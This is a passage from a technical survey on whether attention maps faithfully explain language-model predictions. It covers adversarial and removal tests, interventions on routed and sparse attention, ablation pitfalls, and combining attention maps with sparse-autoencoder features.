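The simpler network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do contain information about which words matter. Some of the benefit may arise because the LSTM processes the whole review before it sets its weights. If it gives more weight to positive words in reviews it has already classified as positive, the weights pass part of its answer to the simpler network.

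The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test, in which a whole model learned to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. Its training loss for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b),$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the adversary. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, KL is a measure of how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights.

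With $\lambda=0$, training did not reward the imitator for having different attention weights, and their average divergence from the original weights was 0.04 to 0.10. With $\lambda=0.001$ on IMDB, the divergence rose to 0.615, while the class probabilities changed by 0.022 on average and F1 stayed at 0.905. A single model can therefore have very different attention weights from the original across a whole test set and still make almost the same predictions.

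Wiegreffe and Pinter admit that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they say that searching text by text greatly exaggerates how easy it is. They also stress that the adversarial weights are usually poor guides for the simpler network, and on IMDB they were worse than equal weights. This supports the idea that ordinary training finds meaningful weights. But it also means that a model can classify well with attention weights that are bad guides to the important words, so good accuracy doesn't show that the attention map is reliable. Other researchers have deliberately trained models so that their attention maps hide what the models use.

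Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, questioned the adversarial training. The adversarial model has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. And without knowing which words are good reasons for a prediction, we can't tell whether very different weights are a misleading explanation or another valid one.

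### Removing tokens until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard. They asked only whether attention weights rank the hidden states by importance to the final decision, leaving aside which input words those hidden states represent. They removed a set $R$ of positions by setting the weights there to zero and rescaling the rest:

$$\alpha'_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j\notin R}\alpha_j}\qquad(i\notin R).$$

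If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the first and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training.

Serrano and Smith tested models that sort texts into five or ten classes, using topic questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models attended only to words, and others attended first to words and then to whole sentences. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, they compared removing the sentence with the highest weight with removing a random one. Neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of texts. In 8 to 12 per cent, only removing the top sentence changed it, and in about 1 to 3 per cent, only removing the random one did. The highest weight is therefore better than chance at identifying a sentence that affects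 the decision, but most decisions stay the same without that sentence, perhaps because several sentences in a text are each enough to identify its topic.

They then removed positions one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision changed. A good ranking puts the positions that matter first, so few removals should be enough. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with ranking by the product of weight and gradient.

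Removing positions in order of attention weight usually changed the model's decision after fewer removals than a random order did, but often took many more removals than ranking by gradient. In every model whose encoder mixed information from neighbouring words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Sometimes the decision changed only after most positions were removed, including many with tiny weights, and an explanation that needs hundreds of words is of little use to a reader even when it is correct.

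The results depended heavily on how far the encoder mixed words. Decisions changed much sooner when each hidden state drew only on its close neighbours, and even sooner when the encoder did no mixing. Without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. This matches the contrast between encoders in the correlation study.

Removing attention weights is a less informative test outside classification. Serrano and Smith point out that almost any removal could change the next word a language model predicts, so a changed output would be weak evidence that the removed weights were important.

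### Why recurrent classifiers tolerate other weights

Tutek and Šnajder found out why shuffling so often makes little difference. The final layer multiplies the averaged hidden state by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$. Since the attention weights add up to 1, its output can be rewritten as

$$W\Bigl(\sum_i\alpha_i h_i\Bigr)+b=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(Wh_i+b).$$

Each bracket on the right is the score the classifier would give if all the attention went to position $i$. If three positions have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, every possible set of weights gives a result between 1.9 and 2.1. The researchers plotted these single-position predictions and found that, in an ordinary LSTM, most words gave nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence, because the network had already spread the information behind the prediction across the text before attention was applied.

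They then discouraged this spreading by penalising the distance between a word's hidden state and its original vector. On AG News, the penalty lowered the average probability that a single position gave the predicted class from 0.887 to 0.615, while F1 fell only from 95.9 to 95.0 out of 100. Shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 14.6 points with the penalty, compared with 3.9 without it.

A model that reacts more strongly to changed weights has fewer alternative maps that give the same answer. The remaining map may still not pick out the right words, and Tutek and Šnajder call for datasets in which people have marked those words. *CAMAL* (2026) reports that training can also improve attention in image models. Attention trained with outlines of the relevant objects did better in tests that removed or restored pixels in order of attention.

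Tutek and Šnajder's figures also support the objection that a model's parts can't simply be exchanged. When they gave a trained IMDB model equal weights, F1 fell by 10.0 points. Wiegreffe and Pinter's IMDB model, which had equal weights from the start of training, scored only 2.3 points below the version with learned attention. The two studies used slightly different networks, but the difference between these drops is large enough to suggest that much of the 10-point drop came from changing one part without letting the others adapt.

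Adding layers, by contrast, made the attention weights matter less. Replacing them with equal weights lowered the score on IMDB by 10.0 points with one LSTM layer, but by only 1.2 points with three layers in a preliminary experiment. Extra layers give the network more opportunity to spread information, and transformers have many layers.

### Words that count against the answer

Softmax weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction. If a review contains "good service" and "horrible garbage" and the model predicts a negative rating, a map may highlight both phrases in the same colour.

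Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They took the token $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight $w(x^*)$, removed it, and calculated the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

A violation occurs when $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For plain attention, this means that the model became more confident after losing the very token that was supposed to support its answer. The study covered nine datasets and eight architectures, including two transformers that answer questions about images. The violation rates for attention and for three combinations with its gradient were:

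| Explanation weight | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 (image questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Multiplying attention by the gradient's sign doesn't change which token ranks first, so the fall from 0.31 to 0.16 on Yelp comes entirely from getting the direction right more often. Using only the gradient's size also helps because it selects tokens with a larger effect.

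The success of the full product is less surprising than it looks. To a first approximation,

$$f(\alpha)-f(\alpha\text{ with }\alpha_i=0)\approx\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha_i},$$

so the product estimates what happens when a token's weight goes to zero. That is one of the three ways in which Liu and colleagues removed tokens, and the other two are similar. Serrano and Smith's removal test gives the product the same advantage.

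The violation rate also ignores the size of the effect. A token whose removal raises confidence by 0.001 counts as much as one whose removal raises it by 0.5, and if the top token has almost no effect, the sign of that effect may be close to chance. The test therefore works best alongside a measure of how much the output changes. It does not challenge the use of a map only to see where a head collected information, since that use makes no claim about the direction of a token's effect. Adding layers raised the violation rate for almost every method, which is a reason for caution with deep transformers.

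### Later tests on transformers

According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models. Recent work has applied the older tests to language models, with mixed results.

*ICE* (2026) applies removal tests to seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, and reports a win rate for each way of ranking words. It counts rates below 50 per cent as anti-faithful. When words were deleted from English texts, the rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of 56 set-ups, most of which ranked words by gradient. The gradient often gave the highest importance to function words at the start of a sentence. For GPT-2, the reported win rates for attention ranged from 44.0 per cent on IMDB to 70.8 per cent on AG News. The older finding that gradients rank words better than attention therefore doesn't seem to hold in general for transformers.

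In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head and layer. The largest constant, 2, raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and they showed signs of harm in the three-billion-parameter one. In OPT-1.3B, the effects were mixed and cancelled out. Replacing the function words themselves did affect predictions, though the effects differed between models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words influence predictions through their hidden states rather than through the attention they receive.

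This evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Adding 2 to a score multiplies that token's weight relative to unchanged tokens by about 7.4, so an average rise of 16 to 24 per cent is surprisingly small. The researchers confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions away, but the missing effects were at distances of 40 to 90. They also ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares pairs of language models on yes-or-no questions. The median agreement between two models on the effects of removing text was 0.451 for whole sentences and 0.168 for single words. Agreement between their attention weights hardly changed from sentences to words. Similar attention in two models is therefore poor evidence that they depend on the same words, although this comparison provides little evidence about whether either model's own attention map is faithful.

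Another problem with removal is that, in large models, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the missing word had no effect on the original answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that such a model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, and may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it is removed.

### What changes when a router selects the tokens

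None of these experiments used a routed transformer, but Jain and Wallace hoped that a related idea would help. In that approach, attention selects a small subset of the inputs, which is then responsible for the output by construction. This holds when the model selects words before mixing information between them. In a routed transformer, a head selects positions whose vectors already contain information from other positions, and a token that one head excludes can still affect the output through another head or layer.

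Shuffling attention weights also tests less in a routed model than it did in the LSTM, because excluded tokens have no weights to shuffle. If the router selects 2,048 of 100,000 tokens and every selected token carries the answer, shuffling their weights will change nothing, even though a different selection might lose the answer. The selection needs its own test, such as the Routing Transformer's comparison with random selection.

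Selecting a short list of tokens does not guarantee a unique attention map either. With so few tokens, a head's output can determine its weights, but in the experiments in this dispute only the prediction has to stay the same. If the prediction depends on a single number, as in a two-class classifier, about 30 of 32 weights can still vary freely within limits.

The objection that a model's parts are trained together is stronger for routed attention, because the router learns along with the heads or learns to imitate them. New attention weights combined with the old selection and gates may be a combination that no training run would produce. A fair adversarial test would have to retrain the router too. It would also have to report changes in selection separately from changes in weight, since a change in selection alone can bring the divergence to its maximum. In models with attention experts,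 researchers would also need to match experts between training runs, since expert 3 in one run may have the same function as expert 7 in another.

Serrano and Smith's method carries over more naturally to routed models. It removes a token and rescales the remaining attention weights, as happens when a router excludes that token, so a routed model has already been trained on rows with tokens missing. The experimenter must still decide whether the next-ranked token fills the free place. Leaving it empty measures the effect of losing one token, while filling it measures the effect of replacing that token with another.

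Deleting a word from the input is riskier than replacing it with a neutral token. In MoBA, which selects blocks of text by their average keys, a deletion shifts every later token one place earlier. Some tokens then move into a different block, and the router may choose differently for reasons unrelated to the deleted word. Replacing the word keeps the block borders where they were. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, which normally leave the selection the same, so they miss the effect of a token that was just below the router's cut-off.

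Multiplying attention weights by the gates still doesn't show whether a word makes a positive or negative label more likely. The gates in MoA and SwitchHead are never negative, so "good service" and "horrible garbage" would still appear in the same colour.

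## Interventions on models with routed attention

An attention map from a routed model can have a dark cell thousands of tokens before the receiving position. To test whether the model depends on this distant text, researchers can change the text and measure whether the predictions get worse. They can also leave the text unchanged and alter the router's selection or its weights.

### Changing the distant text

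*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a released version of the Routing Transformer with 490 million parameters, which reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Only the top two of its 22 layers contain routing heads, and the other 20 attend to nearby tokens. A preliminary check confirmed that the routing heads attend to tokens more than 5,000 positions back.

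Sun and colleagues measured perplexity on about 220,000 tokens from books published before 1919, varying how much preceding text the model received for each token. Beyond 2,000 tokens, more text brought no noticeable improvement overall. They then gave the model longer passages but shuffled the words in the distant part or replaced it with text from another book. As long as the nearest 2,000 tokens stayed intact, changing up to 6,000 others had hardly any effect, though shuffling them lowered perplexity slightly.

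Distant text did help the model predict some tokens. About a tenth of the sampled tokens had last occurred more than 2,000 positions back, such as the name of a character who returns after a long absence. For these, perplexity kept falling as the context grew to 8,000 tokens, and it rose when the researchers deleted the earlier occurrence. In *Keith of the Border*, they changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens before the real Chapter V began. The model's loss on the "V" of the real heading rose by more than 10, so it gave "V" less than a thousandth of the probability it had given before the change.

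Effects like these barely show in an overall average. If perplexity falls by 5 per cent on a tenth of the tokens and stays the same on the rest, overall perplexity falls by only about 0.5 per cent.

The model seems to use the identity of particular distant tokens much more than the overall content of distant passages. When an exact copy of the upcoming words was pasted into the context, the model predicted them easily if the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but a copy more than 2,000 tokens back did not help. The model was also no better than a version without routing heads at picking the true continuation of a passage from six options.

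These results partly support Roy and colleagues' idea that routing helps keep names consistent through a long text. They also suggest that a dark cell far back in a map is more credible as an explanation if it falls on a rare word that is about to recur than if it falls on an ordinary word in an old scene. But Sun and colleagues changed the text, not individual attention weights, so their results can't confirm any single cell as an explanation.

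Replacing the routing heads in the trained model with local heads raised its perplexity by about the same amount whether the context was short or long. Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of routing comes from better modelling of nearby text. Much of the routing heads' benefit therefore has little to do with the distant tokens that set their maps apart from those of local heads.

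### Replacing the retrieved documents

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) ran a related test on a question-answering system. For each question, a search component retrieved seven paragraphs from Wikipedia. A Routing Transformer then took the question and these paragraphs as input and generated an answer about a paragraph long. The questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The paper gives interpretability as one advantage of retrieval, since retrieval should ground the answer in a known source.

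The researchers then gave the trained model random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of the relevant ones. ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human-written answers, fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges had no clear preference. In one setting, they preferred the answer written with relevant paragraphs in 40 per cent of comparisons and the one written with random paragraphs in 33 per cent. In a setting that allowed more varied wording, the figures were 31 and 37 per cent.

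The answers also resembled the relevant paragraphs almost as much when the model had read random paragraphs instead. When the model had read the relevant paragraphs, 34.4 per cent of the nouns and numbers in its answers appeared in those paragraphs but not in the question, compared with 31.7 per cent when it had read random ones. For this system, a dark cell linking a word in the answer to the same word in a retrieved paragraph is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the fact there.

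The steady ROUGE-L score is poor evidence on its own, because repeating the question five times scores 20.0 on the validation data. The human comparisons are better evidence, although the judges found long technical answers hard to assess. Both measures concern the quality of the answers, so attention to the paragraphs could still have changed what the model wrote without improving it.

Krishna and colleagues attribute part of the result to the data. At least 81 per cent of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the model could often answer from what it had learned in training. The human-written answers also had little in common with the retrieved paragraphs, so training did little to make the model use them. Two other systems, built on the unrouted model BART, scored lower with retrieval than BART did without it. The problem is therefore not specific to routed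 attention, and a Routing Transformer trained on better data might well use the retrieved paragraphs.

### Changing the router's selection

When a routed model misses a fact in a long text, its router may have excluded the fact, or its heads may have received the fact but not used it. In *Lost in a Few Heads*, Zhang and Chen (2026) separated these cases by overriding the router of InfLLM-V2-8B, a model that selects blocks of tokens. Its router scores blocks by average keys, much like MoBA's, but averages over short windows within each block.

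The task was to find one entry, the "needle", in a 32,000-token text made up entirely of similar entries. The model found the needle in 63.1 per cent of cases with its own router, compared with 97.8 per cent when every head used full attention. Zhang and Chen then replaced the router's ranking with an exact one, which ranks each block by the total attention it would receive under full attention, without changing the number of blocks the model read. Using this ranking while the model read the question and wrote the answer raised accuracy to 95.3 per cent. The model had therefore been reading enough blocks to include the right one, but the router had ranked that block too low.

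To find the heads responsible, they blended each head's ordinary output with its output under full attention:

$$o(\alpha)=o^{\text{routed}}+\alpha\,\bigl(o^{\text{full}}-o^{\text{routed}}\bigr).$$

They moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in all heads together and measured, at 16 points, how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded to changes in each head's own $\alpha$. Adding up a head's responses across these points gives its share of the improvement. Measuring only at $\alpha = 0$ would misjudge heads that become useful once other heads are working.

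Three heads stood out, one each in layers 9, 16 and 22. (In this model, several query heads share one set of keys, values and selected blocks, and Zhang and Chen treat each such group as a unit.) They confirmed the result by changing only those heads:

| Change to the model | Needles found |
|---|---|
| None | 63.1% |
| Full attention in the three heads | 96.0% |
| Full attention in all the other heads | 65.2% |
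| Exact ranking in the three heads, same number of blocks | 94.7% |
| Full attention in all heads | 97.8% |

Repairing three heads at random changed nothing, so the choice of heads matters.

A reader who searched the attention maps for dark cells on the needle would miss these three heads, which explain the failure. Each head attends to the needle when its router selects the block containing it, but the router usually excludes that block, so the cell is blank. Zhang and Chen also ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to the needle, and the top heads were others whose routers already selected that block.

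The cause is mostly the averaging of keys. Suppose that one key in a block of $L$ tokens scores $\Delta$ higher than its neighbours, while every key in a competing block scores $\delta$ higher. An exact ranking always puts the needle's block first if

$$\Delta>\delta+\ln L,$$

but a router that averages over windows of $w$ keys prefers the competitor if

$$\Delta<w\delta .$$

With $L=64$, $w=32$ and $\delta=0.5$, the router loses any needle with $\Delta$ between about 4.7 and 16, although an exact ranking would keep it. At $\Delta=10$, the needle's block would receive about 200 times as much attention as the competitor, but its window average is only 0.31, compared with the competitor's 0.5.

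The number of heads that cause the problem depends on the router. In Qwen3-8B with a different block router, using full attention in 18 of 288 heads raised accuracy from 29.8 to 97.7 per cent. In models with MoBA, many heads had the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, which selects individual tokens, lost no accuracy on this task.

A repair that helps on one task can hurt performance on another. InfLLM-V2-8B's score for extracting the most common words from a text fell from 45.5 to 33.9 when the three heads used full attention, but rose to 51.6 when every head did. The effect of changing the three heads therefore depends on both the task and the rest of the model, so the heads are not simply defective.

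*Lost in a Few Heads* checks that the tool for overriding the router, when inactive, reproduces the original selections exactly. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar control. Replaying the original selections did not disturb the models' outputs, but forcing different selections changed them. The changes therefore came from the selections and not from the experimental procedure.

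In another of its tests, cutting a block of text off from attention across blocks reduced the block's influence on the model's raw output scores from 4.48 to exactly zero. Attention is the only way for information to pass between positions in a transformer, so complete isolation had to give zero. Relevant blocks tended to gain influence when the router kept them and discarded others. This fits how softmax works, since it raises the remaining weights whenever a source is removed. Losing attention between blocks reduced their influence, and the balance between these two effects varied with the model and the task.

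### Learned and random routers

Attention heads may adapt to whatever router they are trained with, so a router can make a large difference to a trained model even if training with a random one would have worked almost as well. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, tested this in a language model with 31 million parameters. The router used two small matrices per head to score every pair of tokens, and a sigmoid turned each score into a gate on the attention between them. In one version, the router learned together with the rest of the model, and in the other, it kept its random starting values while the rest learned.

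Aquino-Michaels also compared learned and random routers in models that had already trained with full attention, allowing different numbers of layers to adapt. The perplexities were:

| Model | Parts that could adapt to the router | Learned router | Random router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million parameters | Whole model | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| 31 million parameters | None | 37.29 | 46.86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 10.71 | 42.26 |
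| Qwen3-1.7B | Attention in 2 of 28 layers | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Attention in 4 layers | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Attention in 8 layers | 10.48 | 17.40 |

When the model could not adapt, the learned router performed much better than the random one. The more layers could adapt, the better the random router performed, while the learned router's results stayed nearly the same. Aquino-Michaels calls this routing absorption and suggests that it happens because the rest of the small model has about 80 times as many parameters as the router.

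In the model trained together with its router, replacing the router's scores with noise had little effect, and the scores predicted the attention weights little better than chance. A plot of that router's preferences would explain almost nothing about the model's predictions, even if the plot looked orderly.

This result may not hold for every routed model. Both jointly trained versions were much worse than the same model without a router, which had a perplexity of 37.32. This router may have failed to learn anything useful, and a successful one might be harder to replace. The sigmoid gates also only weakened connections and did not exclude tokens. When Aquino-Michaels used strict selection instead, the learned and random versions tied at a perplexity of about 71.2, but only because his implementation gave the router no training signal.

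The random router multiplies each token's vector by fixed random matrices, so similar tokens always get similar scores, and the model can learn to use these regularities. It can't do that if the selection keeps changing. After training with a new random mask at every step, the small model had a perplexity of 78.2 even with the mask removed.

In the Routing Transformer's image experiment, by contrast, random selection was clearly worse than learned selection. Aquino-Michaels acknowledges that designs with other forms of selection may behave differently. He proposes testing Native Sparse Attention directly by replacing its learned selection with random selection and keeping its other two branches.

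Joint training can also be difficult because the router and the attention heads both start untrained. Piękos and colleagues write that in Mixture of Sparse Attention, early selections are largely random, so the heads learn little from them, and the router in turn learns little from the heads. Their models with only routed heads stopped improving earlier than the baseline. DeepSeek-AI's method avoids this problem because its indexer first learns from a model that uses full attention. The large gap in the "None" rows of the table suggests that training the indexer first is sensible.

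The length of training also affects the comparison. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares learned routing with fixed random routing among feed-forward experts in small transformers trained on modular addition. All five runs with learned routing solved the task, typically after about 10,000 passes through the data. Four of the five runs with random routing also solved it, typically after 27,500 passes, and the fifth was still at chance accuracy after 40,000. A comparison after 15,000 passes would have wrongly suggested that the task requires learned routing. The experiment didn't cover attention experts, but the same comparison would be possible for the router in MoA.

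Researchers have also tested the fixed rules that many routers follow. Native Sparse Attention always selects the first block, so a dark first column in its maps might reflect only that rule. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model that originally had a similar rule and a second rule that forced it to select nearby tokens. When the developers trained the model without either rule, it still attended to the start of the text when this was useful and often selected nearby tokens, and its quality hardly changed. The same pattern in a map can therefore come from a rule or from training, and in this case only retraining without the rule could distinguish the two.

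### Routing weights between layers

Block Attention Residuals, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, apply softmax to earlier layers instead of earlier tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each sublayer (an attention step or a feed-forward step) adds its result to the running representation:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

All earlier results therefore enter the sum at full strength. Attention Residuals replace the sum with a weighted average of the earlier representations:

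$$h_{\ell+1}=\alpha_0h_0+\alpha_1h_1+\dots+\alpha_\ell h_\ell .$$

The model computes these weights from the content, and they add up to 1. To save memory, the block version groups the layers into blocks and averages over a few sources: the original token embedding, a summary of each completed block, and the current, unfinished block. A plot of these weights resembles an attention map with layers in place of tokens.

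In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) asked whether such a plot reveals how the model works. He compared two models with 0.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and the same basic architecture. One was trained with Block Attention Residuals from the start. The other was an ordinary transformer that he loaded into the routed code after training, so it also produced routing weights.

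In this wrapped model, the parameters that would make the weights depend on content are all zero. Only a fixed bonus $\beta=3$ for the current block remains, and with $S$ sources the current block's weight is

$$\alpha_{\text{current}}=\frac{e^{\beta}}{S-1+e^{\beta}} .$$

The formula gives the current block a weight of 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight. The average over the whole model is 0.840, exactly what Javadov measured. A plot of the weights would show a strong and consistent preference for the current block, but this preference follows from the formula and would be the same for any input. The weights contain nothing the model learned, but they still affect its output. Removing the current block as a source lowered accuracy from 0.560 to 0.305.

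The test had 200 short prompts. Each listed two to four names with a word for each, such as a colour or shape, and the models had to choose the word that belonged to one of the names from four answers. Javadov removed sources by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the others, as Serrano and Smith did with positions in a text. If a feed-forward sublayer gives the embedding a weight of 0.228 and the current block 0.603, removing the embedding raises the current block's weight to 0.603/0.772, or 0.78.

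For the model that trained with routing, the table compares the average weight of each source with the cost of removing it, which is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer:

| Source | Weight in attention sublayers | Cost of removal | Weight in feed-forward sublayers | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Previous completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
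| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward sublayers, the current block has more than two and a half times the weight of the embedding, but removing the embedding lowers the log-probability of the correct answer about five times as much as removing the current block does. Removing the embedding divides the probability of the correct answer by about 590, compared with about 3.5 for the current block. The previous completed block has a weight of almost 0.1 in both kinds of sublayer, but removing it has no detectable effect in either.

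Nearly all of the embedding's effect came from feed-forward sublayers in the first third of the model, and nearly all of the older blocks' effect came from attention sublayers in the last third. The current block mattered mainly in the first third.

This concentration complicates the comparison between weight and effect. The weights in the table are averages over all depths, at the final token of prompts that the model answered correctly, while the effects are measured on all 200 prompts. Early layers have few sources available, so the embedding may have a much larger weight there than 0.228, and weight and effect might agree more closely if compared at each depth. Still, Javadov shows that the average weight, which a reader would most naturally take from a summary plot, is a poor guide to importance.

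The wrapped model gives cleaner evidence that equal weights can have very different effects. The current block's average weight is 0.840 in both kinds of sublayer, but removing the block worsened performance by 2.64 in the attention sublayers and 8.82 in the feed-forward sublayers.

Researchers have found similar gaps between attention weights and causal effects in ordinary attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a transformer for a number theory problem, in which each input position stands for a whole number. The positions for 11 and 13 received the most attention. But when the researchers replaced the model's internal activations at one position at a time, the position for 31 had the largest effect, even though it received almost no attention. The position for 11 was not among the top ten. The attention weights did correctly indicate that prime numbers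 mattered in general.

Javadov lists several limits. He used one synthetic task and two models of a single size, and neither model answered much more than half of the prompts correctly (guessing would get a quarter right). He did not test an ordinary model given further training with routing, so the learned pattern might not require training from scratch. A source that can be removed without hurting performance may still carry information that the model can also get elsewhere. Because the design routes between layers, the results show that routing weights can mislead, but not how often token-level attention maps do.

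### What an ablation can prove

If removing a component makes the predictions worse, the trained model depended on it for those inputs, provided that the removal did no unrelated damage. Kadem and Zheng describe two common ways to remove a head. One replaces its output with zero, and the other replaces it with its average over a dataset. Suppose one number in a head's output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, with an average of 5. Replacing it with zero removes a nearly constant value that later layers have always received, and this alone may make the predictions worse. Replacing it with 5 removes only the variation, which can carry information about the input.

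When an intervention replaces an attention expert's output with its average, the average should cover only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. If the router selects the expert for one token in ten, averaging over all tokens, with zeros for the other nine, gives a tenth of the expert's usual output. Later layers may never have received such a value.

Measuring the damage over all tokens is also a mistake when a component has a narrow role. An expert for place names could be essential for those names even if removing it hardly changes overall perplexity, just as distant text hardly affected the average in the Routing Transformer.

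Finding no effect from an ablation is weaker evidence than finding one, because other components may compensate. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both ruins the answer. Kadem and Zheng point out that tests of single components rely on the assumption that the effect of removing one does not depend on the others, which is often false. In Javadov's wrapped model, for example, removing the current block from the feed-forward sublayers alone worsened the result by 8.82, but removing it from both kinds of sublayer worsened it by 8.24. The effects of separate ablations therefore can't simply be added together.

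Repairing a component supports a different conclusion from removing it. Zhang and Chen showed that correcting the selection in three heads was enough, given the rest of the model, to return accuracy almost to the level of full attention. Javadov's removals show that the model needs the embedding, but not that the embedding is enough. When he kept it as the only source, accuracy fell to 0.215, slightly below guessing.

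An ablation also can't show that a similar model would need the component if trained without it. When Sun and colleagues replaced routing heads, perplexity on the validation books rose from 35.2 to about 40. A separately trained local model scored 36.5. Most of the increase thus disappeared when the model could learn without routing heads, although the local model's two extra layers may also have helped.

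*Optimizing Native Sparse Attention with Latent Attention and Local Global Alternating Strategies* (2025) tests Native Sparse Attention both by removing a branch from a trained model and by training new models without it. The paper reports that having a window of recent tokens appears to weaken the branch that selects distant blocks. It attributes this to the window being easier to learn and becoming a shortcut. If so, removing the selection branch from a trained model would underestimate how useful that branch could have been.

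Even a well-controlled ablation doesn't show what information the component carried. The embedding is clearly important to the early feed-forward sublayers of Javadov's model, but the size of the effect doesn't show whether they use the embedding to identify the name, the word that belongs to that name, or the format of the list.

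## Attention maps combined with analysis of internal features

An ablation can show that a model depends on a head, and an attention map shows where the head collects information. To find out what that information is, researchers break the model's internal vectors into features, which are directions that each represent one recognisable property, such as "this token ends a line".

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present the AI company Anthropic's tool for combining such features with attention maps. They start from a head's maps on a broad sample of text, because a head can behave quite differently there than on examples written to test a single task. Their four case studies come from the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 and don't deal with routed attention. But they found a head with several unrelated roles, which raises the question of whether a router could separate them.

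### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head's matrices work in pairs. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, form the query-key circuit, which determines where the head looks. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output projection $W_O$ form the output-value circuit, which determines what it copies from there. For receiving position $t$ and source position $s$,

$$\text{score}_{t,s}=x_t\,W_QW_K^{\top}x_s^{\top},\qquad \text{contribution}_{t,s}=a_{t,s}\;x_s\,W_VW_O .$$

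Dividing the scores by $\sqrt d$ and applying softmax gives the attention weights $a_{t,s}$. The map shows the result of the query-key circuit, but not which properties of the two tokens produced it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a way to find those properties. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i(t)$ at position $t$, then

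$$x_t\approx\sum_i f_i(t)\,d_i,\qquad \text{score}_{t,s}\approx\sum_i\sum_j f_i(t)\,f_j(s)\;d_iW_QW_K^{\top}d_j^{\top}.$$

Each term in the score belongs to one pair of features, one at the receiving position and one at the source. The exact score also has terms for a constant and for the part of each vector that the autoencoder does not reproduce.

In one example, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features contributed to the relevant attention scores. One pair matched "Mary" with "token after Mary". In the other, both positions had a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle.

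A large contribution to a score doesn't always explain why one source received more attention than another. Suppose the text also mentions Aunt Sally. After division by $\sqrt d$, the "Mary" pair adds 3 to the score of "Sue" and nothing to that of "Sally", while the aunt-or-uncle pair adds 2 to both. "Sue" then gets $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as "Sally", entirely because of the "Mary" pair. The aunt-or-uncle pair only increases the attention to both names relative to the other words. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit and have no automatic way to find the important pairs that kept attention away from other sources.

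The researchers tested their interpretation by changing features inside the model. In a similar text about Aunt Sally, they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally", but only in the query-key circuits of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This required changing roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads. When they held the attention weights of the other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests the other heads had been compensating.

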